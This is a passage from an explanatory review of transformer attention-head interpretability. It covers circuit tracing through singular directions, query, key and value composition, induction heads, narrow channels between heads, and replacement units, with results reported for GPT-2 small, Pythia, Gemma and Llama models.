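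The method was tested on single heads trained on a retrieval task, where the right answer was known. Each of 16 items had one of ten labels and two hidden properties, one made up of r_1 independent numbers and the other of r_2. A selector shared both properties with one of the items, and the head had to find that item and return its label. The method recovered both r_1 and r_2 as long as their sum was below the head dimension, which was 8 or 16. Swapping two items' key coordinates in the recovered directions moved all of the attention from one item to the other, while swapping them in random directions moved much less.

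When r_1 + r_2 exceeded the head dimension, the estimates were wrong. The head had represented both properties in too few dimensions, so parts of one interacted with parts of the other. Most heads still solved the task almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues think softmax makes this possible, since the right item only has to score highest, which it can do despite some interference. Nobody knows how often heads in real language models compress properties this way.

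Lee and colleagues then turned to Llama 3.1 8B. In one experiment, prompts listed items from several categories and ended by naming a category. They chose the three heads that attended most selectively to the items in that category. In another experiment, prompts placed nine objects in lettered boxes ("the jam is in box Z") and asked where one of them was. A head can find the right box by the object's place in the list or by the word itself, and they looked for both methods.

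| Property | Dimensions | Effect of swapping it between two keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category, such as fruit or animal | 1 per category | moves some of the attention |
| Place in the list | usually 2 or 3 | moves some of the attention |
| Identity of the object | usually 9 or 10 | moves some of the attention |
| Place and identity together | – | moves most of the attention |

Swapping random directions had much less effect. For the boxes, the number of dimensions levelled off as the researchers added objects, so it doesn't simply reflect how many objects they used.

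Because a score is linear in the query, the researchers could also divide the scores for the boxes into a part for place, a part for identity and a remainder. In the example they show, identity contributes more than place, and the remainder is noticeable. The division isn't unique, because if the directions for place and identity overlap, the shared part goes to whichever one the researchers remove first.

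The unexplained part of the score is both an advantage and a shortcoming of this method. It measures how much the researcher's hypothesis misses, but explaining it would take another hypothesis. The method also doesn't show whether the model treats the property as one unit. In the retrieval task, heads with enough capacity split each property into its separate numbers, although ΔC grouped them together.

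### Which earlier parts of the model caused the attention?

The singular vectors of W_QK can be used to find pairs without a dictionary or a property chosen in advance. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that the signals through which heads in GPT-2 small influence one another often lie in just a few of these directions. The approach assumes that singular vectors line up with features, although features, unlike singular vectors, needn't be perpendicular to one another. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives conditions under which alignment provably occurs and reports that its predictions hold in GPT-2 and Pythia.

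Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, used the directions to look for causes. When a head attends from position i to position j, they look for the smallest set of earlier components (heads, feed-forward networks and the token embedding), and the smallest set of directions, without which it would not have done so. To take rivals into account, they replaced the score with what their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, calls relative attention:

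c_ij = s_ij − (average score of the other visible positions)

This number is linear in the scores, so it splits into parts as easily as a score does. It is always positive when position j gets more than an equal share of the weight, but a positive value doesn't guarantee such a share. If three positions have scores of 2, 3 and −10, the first has a relative attention of 5.5 but only 27% of the weight. This is because a single high score elsewhere can greatly reduce a position's softmax weight while barely changing the average score.

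Franco and colleagues corrected this in 2026 by working with the softmax weight itself. They split the output of every earlier component along every singular direction and treat each piece as a candidate signal. They rank the candidates with integrated gradients, then remove them one by one, recomputing the softmax weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. They repeat the procedure for each head that wrote a selected signal, which produces a graph for a single prompt from one run of the model.

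The new graphs are far smaller than those of the 2025 method, as the table shows for two tasks. In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". In the pronoun task, it chooses between "he" and "she".

| Task | Model | Components, 2025 method | Components, 2026 method | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, 2026 method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
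| Names | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Names | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Names | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Pronouns | GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |

The procedure keeps selecting signals until removing them lowers the attention weight, so that drop isn't evidence that the signals matter for the answer. Franco and colleagues tested this separately on the name task. Removing some of the signals often changed the model's performance measurably, even though the hidden states stayed almost the same (the cosine similarity between old and new was about 0.99).

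Most of the selected signals use a single singular direction, which makes them easier to label. A language model read the texts where each signal is strongest and proposed a description of the signal. The description passed if a judge model accepted it more often for such texts than for random ones, so passing only means that it does better than chance. The pass rate was 63% in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The lower rate in Gemma, the largest of the three, suggests that the method may work less well on much larger models, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

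Another weakness is that the researchers set the threshold by a rule of thumb. The trace also ends whenever a signal comes from a feed-forward network, because the method doesn't explain what caused the network to produce that signal.

Tracing each prompt separately shows that GPT-2 small's graphs for the name task fall into two groups, depending on whether the answer is the first or second name. An average over prompts would hide this difference. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" labeled "second item in a parallel pair", and another head writes the same signal at the final "to". Head 9 in layer 9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the answer is the first name, this signal doesn't help, and the same head responds to vaguer signals about parallel structure.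 It copies the right name to the output in both cases, but different signals make it attend to that name.

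## How do heads combine, and is the single head the right unit?

Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small picks the right name only because the outputs of earlier heads direct its attention. Heads in different layers can combine this way because each adds its output to the hidden states that later heads read. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three forms, depending on whether the later head reads the earlier head's output through its queries, keys or values.

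### Three ways to read an earlier head

Take a model with two attention layers, no feed-forward networks and no normalisation, and consider an earlier head a and a later head b. Let e_j be the token embedding at position j. Head a collects a weighted average of embeddings there:

m_j = A^a_j1 e_1 + A^a_j2 e_2 + ... + A^a_jj e_j

If we ignore all other heads, head b reads the hidden state x_j = e_j + W_OV^a m_j. Its score is bilinear, so it splits into four terms (before scaling):

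| Term in the score of i on j | What it uses |
| --- | --- |
| e_i^T W_QK^b e_j | the two tokens alone |
| m_i^T (W_OV^a)^T W_QK^b e_j | query composition |
| e_i^T W_QK^b W_OV^a m_j | key composition |
| m_i^T (W_OV^a)^T W_QK^b W_OV^a m_j | query and key composition together |

Query and key composition act before the softmax, so they change where head b attends. Value composition leaves head b's pattern alone and changes what it picks up. The part of head b's output that has passed through both heads, at all positions at once, is

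W_OV^b W_OV^a E (A^b A^a)^T

where the columns of E are the embeddings. A single head with the OV matrix W_OV^b W_OV^a and the attention pattern A^b A^a would write exactly this. The rows of A^b A^a even sum to one, as they should. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual head.

Suppose a second copy of the small head follows the first. The first copy changes the three hidden states to (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.595, 1). In the second copy, the scores of position 3 are 0, 1.19 and 1.19 instead of 0, 2 and 2. Query composition causes the whole change, because the first copy lowered the entry of x_3 that the query reads. There is no key composition, because the small head writes only to the first entry and its key reads only the second.

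The second copy's weights at position 3 are 0.132, 0.434 and 0.434. Multiplying the two attention patterns gives the virtual head's weights, 0.377, 0.420 and 0.203. The small head's W_OV happens to equal its own square, so the virtual head has the same OV matrix and writes about −0.04 in the first entry. The second copy writes −0.346 in that entry in total, and the remaining −0.302 comes from reading the original states directly.

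A virtual head can attend to a token that neither of its component heads attends to. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into one that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but none that attended two tokens back, and they suggested that virtual heads may already do this. Virtual heads are also numerous. In gpt-oss-120b, 2,304 heads form about 2.6 million pairs across different layers. Attention rollout multiplies attention patterns in the same way but leaves out the OV matrices.

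### Measuring composition from the weights

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues compared the Frobenius norm of the product of two matrices with the norms of the individual matrices. The Frobenius norm of a matrix M, written ‖M‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

query composition: ‖(W_QK^b)^T W_OV^a‖ / (‖W_QK^b‖ ‖W_OV^a‖)

key composition: ‖W_QK^b W_OV^a‖ / (‖W_QK^b‖ ‖W_OV^a‖)

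value composition: ‖W_OV^b W_OV^a‖ / (‖W_OV^b‖ ‖W_OV^a‖)

The score is 0 if head b reads none of the directions that head a writes, and it can't exceed 1. For the two copies of the small head, it is 1 for queries, 0 for keys and 0.71 for values.

Unrelated heads also have scores above zero, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the score expected from random matrices of the same shapes. If one matrix is randomly oriented relative to the other, the squared score averages 1/d, where d is the size of the hidden state, so a typical score is 1/√d. This is 0.036 when d is 768, but 0.71 when d is 2. The value composition in the small example is therefore no stronger than chance.

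The original figure of these scores was wrong. For the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied most closely, it showed almost nothing except key composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The error came from a shortcut in their software that moves a factor from one end of a matrix product to the other. This preserves the product's non-zero eigenvalues but changes its Frobenius norm. For the small head's query composition, for example, the shortcut gives a norm of 2 instead of the correct 2.83.

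The corrected figure still shows the key composition, but also shows that two of the second-layer heads read from another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The model therefore has more composition than the original text suggests. One mechanism stood out in the faulty number because it measured how far a later head's queries use the directions an earlier head writes to, an overlap that an induction head needs.

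### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and the current token is a later "Harry". The model can predict "Potter" in three steps:

1. At "Potter", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to "Harry" and adds a vector to the hidden state that records "Harry" as the preceding token. It does the same at every other position with that position's predecessor.
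2. At the later "Harry", the induction head computes a query from the current token. The key at "Potter" contains the record of "Harry", so the two match and the score is high.
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "Potter" from the attended position and raises its logit.

The second step is key composition. If head a puts all its weight on the previous token, m_j is simply e_(j−1), and the key-composition term becomes

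e_i^T W_QK^b W_OV^a e_(j−1)

One term in an induction head's score compares the current token with the token before the attended one. If this term adds 10 to the score for a match and nothing otherwise, a single match among 1,000 visible positions gets 96% of the weight. When there is no match, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token and output almost nothing.

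A single attention layer can't do this, because its key at "Potter" depends only on the token "Potter" and its position. The copying heads of one-layer models instead rely on learned statistics about which tokens plausibly follow others. An induction head can work even if the pair never appeared in training.

A post by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) restates the induction mechanism in terms of features. A previous-token head turns a feature X into a feature for "the previous token was X", and the induction head's OV matrix turns X into a feature that makes the model output X. In this account, the QK matrix can also match earlier context. If Y came just before the current token, the matrix favours positions with Y two tokens earlier. That would help when "Harry" has occurred several times with different continuations.

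Models that add position vectors to the residual stream can implement induction another way. An earlier head can find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy its position, and a later head can then attend to the position after it. This uses query composition instead of key composition.

### The evidence from a two-layer model

If this account is right, induction heads should work even on meaningless text. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. In the repeats, the heads attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, as predicted. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with random tokens, so this is strong evidence about where the heads attend.

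They then tested the weights with the eigenvalue summary they had used to detect copying. An induction head should copy what it attends to, so the eigenvalues of W_U W_OV^b W_E should be mostly positive. It should also match identical tokens, so the same should hold for

W_E^T W_QK^b W_OV^a W_E

where a is the previous-token head. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both tests. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads by their strong key composition, which could make the second test look circular. But a large product can have eigenvalues of either sign, so the choice of heads didn't guarantee the result.

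Virtual heads mattered little in this model. To measure their effect, Elhage and colleagues recorded all attention patterns and held them fixed in later runs. In the first, they computed every head's output but added none to the residual stream, which left only the direct path from token to prediction. In the second, they added the outputs saved from the first. The heads had computed these outputs from the embeddings alone, so the second run included every path through one head and none through two. Repeating the step added the paths through two heads, which lowered the loss only slightly.

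Because the attention patterns are fixed, this tests only value composition. Every run included the effect of key composition on those patterns. Elhage and colleagues also expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, and a two-layer model has only one layer where value composition can happen.

An accurate heat map of an induction head can still mislead. At the later "Harry", the map highlights "Potter", the token the head copies. But the head attends to "Potter" because of the earlier "Harry", which may hardly appear on the map.

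### Induction in larger models

Researchers now usually identify induction heads by a score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a prompt of N = 1,000 common tokens repeated once, and averages one weight over the positions i of the second copy, apart from the last:

induction score = average of A_i,(i−N+1)

The prefix-matching induction score uses a sequence of N tokens followed by a copy of itself. It measures how much of a head's attention at position i in the second copy goes to position i − N + 1, which holds the token that followed the current one in the first copy. A perfect induction head would score 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured these scores in eight small open models. The best head in each scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head, which suggests that training regularly produces induction heads.

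How much induction heads matter to what models do is less settled. Elhage and colleagues thought they were a main cause of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that removing induction heads damages in-context learning in attention-only models, and that the heads emerge abruptly in training, just when in-context learning improves sharply. It adds that the mechanism is more complex in models with more layers and feed-forward networks.

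Feed-forward networks contribute a good deal even in small models. When *Reading Without a Reader* removed the top induction head of Pythia-70M, a score for completing copied sequences fell by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward network in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Across the eight models, those with stronger induction heads tended to gain more from context, but with so few models the correlation of 0.57 could be chance.

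Which heads matter more also depends on the kind of in-context learning. The output of a function-vector head represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as translating into French. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) removed these heads and induction heads separately from three models. Removing function-vector heads did more harm to learning from a few examples, while removing induction heads did more harm to the general improvement in prediction over the course of a text. The harm from removing induction heads grew with position, which fits how they work, because a longer text contains more sequences for them to continue.

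Induction in large models also goes beyond exact repetition. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads respond partly to features for names of aunts and uncles. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found features that support induction on surnames, words for spatial directions, and syllables in words that start with C or K.

### Several jobs per head, several heads per job

Most heads are harder to describe than the induction head, which has a clear function. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but also help to form acronyms, copy tokens and pick larger numbers.

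*Beyond Components* found several functions within head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which helps with the name task. Names have an average activation of +3.52 along the head's seventh singular direction, while action words such as "went" and "gave" average −4.44. The twenty-eighth direction responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention, and the first direction responds to the first token of the text. These descriptions come from inspecting activations, and the paper acknowledges that it has not fully established what each direction causes.

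A single job can also be shared by several heads. He et al. broke the attention layers of Pythia-160M into thousands of smaller units and counted how many of the original heads were needed to account for 90% of each unit. One head was enough for about half of the units, about a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. (These figures, from the paper's appendix, imply that about half of the units are spread over several heads, but the main text puts the share at only about 25%.) For example, two induction heads in the same layer contribute almost equally to a unit that continues sequences specifically with the word "you".

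Heads can compensate for one another, so it is risky to judge a head by removing it. Suppose either of two heads can supply a name to the output. Removing only one changes nothing, so a researcher who removes heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both destroys the answer. GPT-2 small has heads that researchers call backup name movers because they copy the name when the usual heads can't. Kamath and colleagues suspected similar compensation in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

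One head can compensate for another without duplicating it. If a copying head stops promoting a name, the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small suppresses that name less, which offsets part of the drop in the name's logit. Kamath and colleagues held later attention patterns fixed, which prevents compensation through changes in attention, but later feed-forward networks can still respond to the original change.

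### Narrow channels between heads

If a head does several jobs, other heads may read only the part of its output that concerns one of them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such channels in GPT-2 small. They started from the known mechanism for prompts such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to":

- A duplicate-token head in layer 3 marks "John" as a repeated name.
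- Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 read this mark through their values.
- Head 9 in layer 9, the mover head, reads the inhibition heads' output through its queries. It then attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

The composition scores of whole heads didn't reveal this chain. Pairs of heads that researchers knew to interact often scored no higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition to split each OV matrix into rank-one pieces, σ u v^T, and scored the pieces separately. For query composition, the score of one piece simplifies to

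‖(W_QK^b)^T u‖ / ‖W_QK^b‖

which measures how strongly the later head's queries respond to the one direction u that the piece writes. In an inhibition head in layer 8, one piece scored five standard deviations above the average of the head's pieces. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant piece, and the duplicate-token head had two.

One measure of inhibition is the mover head's attention weight on the correct name minus its weight on the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the dominant piece of a single inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7% to 14%. Keeping only one selected piece per inhibition head lowered the average difference from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the piece with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04. So a few directions out of 64 per head carry much of the signal, and they aren't the ones with the largest singular values.

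The signal encodes a name's position in the list rather than the name. Increasing or decreasing it moved the mover head's attention between the first and second names, regardless of which was correct. When Merullo and colleagues copied the signal from a prompt with the opposite answer, the model's preference for its original answer fell by 97.5%, but its answer changed to the other name in only 35% of cases. A direction optimised for this purpose achieved 111.5% and 45.1%, so the direction they found from the weights was nearly as good.

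The channel also helps explain a failure on longer lists. In another task, a prompt lists some objects and then repeats all but one, and the model has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues set the activity along three inhibition directions according to the position of the correct object. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The intervention requires knowing the answer's position, so it can't repair the model, but it shows that the model could use this channel better than it does.

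Induction is an exception. Merullo and colleagues found no single component that stood out in the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head. The mechanism would lead us to expect this, because an induction head has to distinguish thousands of possible preceding tokens, which one or two directions can't do. Single directions are a good unit for a signal such as "avoid the first name" but a poor one for matching arbitrary tokens.

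### How many directions does a task need?

*Beyond Components* selected directions by their effect on a task. It gave every singular direction in GPT-2 small's heads and feed-forward networks a number between 0 and 1, then trained these numbers to preserve the model's predictions while using as few directions as possible. The table compares the reduced model with the full one. KL divergence measures how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical.

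| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, reduced model | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a name | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Choosing a larger number | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | – | 0.33 |

The low exact match for numbers is a less serious problem than it looks, because many different numbers can be correct. For the name task, most of the selected directions lie in heads that earlier work had already linked to that task, so using directions instead of whole heads as the unit refines the earlier list of heads more than it replaces it.

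The share of directions is small partly because the tasks are narrow. A prompt about two names doesn't use most of a language model's abilities, so most of the model's directions should be dispensable on that prompt, whatever the right unit is. Testing whether the same few directions explain a head's behaviour on ordinary text would be more informative.

### Replacing the heads

A more radical approach is to train a new set of units to replace an attention layer. In low-rank sparse attention (He et al.), each unit has a single number as its value and writes in a single direction. There are far more units than the original layer has heads, but only a few are active at each position.

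| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Replacement units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Separate pairs of query and key matrices | 96 | 256 |

The units are often easy to describe. For the prompt "36+62=" in Llama 3.1 8B, three units carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. He et al. also found units for induction, copy suppression and attention sinks.

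To test this more generally, they had GPT-4o describe each unit from its top-scoring examples and then predict the unit's behaviour from the description. They did the same for features from sparse autoencoders. Over 24 comparisons in Pythia-160M, the new units did better in 6, worse in 3 and about equally well in 15, so they are about as interpretable as the features. A researcher can also examine the attention pattern behind each unit, but in Pythia-160M each group of 64 units shares one pair of query and key matrices, and therefore one pattern.

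In an experiment on Pythia-160M, the replacement left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, and most of its units were inactive. In early attempts, He et al. also failed to find units that compose through queries or keys, so the replacement has not yet reproduced the kind of composition that makes induction possible.

Jermyn and colleagues kept the original attention patterns and let features combine them. Their multi-token transcoder detects a feature at one position, moves its activation to other positions and writes a vector there. Each feature has its own mixture of the layer's patterns:

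pattern of feature f = c_f1 A^1 + c_f2 A^2 + ... + c_fH A^H

where H is the number of heads and the c's are learned numbers, which can be negative. With 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, many had clear functions. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s.

One experiment restricted each feature to a single head to test whether features need several. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and more often moved information between tokens that seemed unrelated. Some decline was inevitable because a mixture of heads is more flexible than a single head, but the size of the decline and the messier features are still reasonable evidence that jobs are spread over several heads.

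Jobs may also be spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. They describe all of these results as preliminary. Their transcoder also uses the original heads' attention patterns, so it can show which heads move a feature but not why those heads attend where they do.

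### Why heads remain useful units

One reason to treat the single head as the unit is that the model explicitly computes it, which is not true of the alternatives. Each head applies softmax to its own scores, so raising one position's weight lowers the weights of other positions in that head but not in other heads. The matrix G discussed earlier can mix a head's query and key coordinates without changing any score, but heads with different attention patterns cannot be mixed in this way.

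The boundary matters less for what heads write. If two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern A, their combined output is

(W_OV^1 + W_OV^2) X A^T

A single, wider head could write the same thing, and how the work is split between the two heads is arbitrary. Many of the features that Jermyn and colleagues found have nearly identical mixtures of patterns, so they move different information between nearly the same positions. Such features are better described as a shared pattern with many separate write directions than as a whole head or a set of unrelated units.

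Experiments by He and colleagues support keeping the head as the unit for attention patterns. Their replacement performed much worse when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, or when it had fewer distinct pairs of query and key matrices than there were original heads. At the default settings, a group of units that share query and key matrices closely resembles an ordinary head with only some of its value directions active at a time.

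Names such as "induction head" are also accurate for some heads. When He and colleagues measured how much each of Pythia-160M's 144 heads contributes to induction, one head scored 4.00 and the next highest 0.89. The induction features of Jermyn and colleagues likewise rely mainly on heads already identified as induction heads. No one has yet explained why training concentrates induction in a few heads and spreads other jobs more widely, a question that He and colleagues raise.
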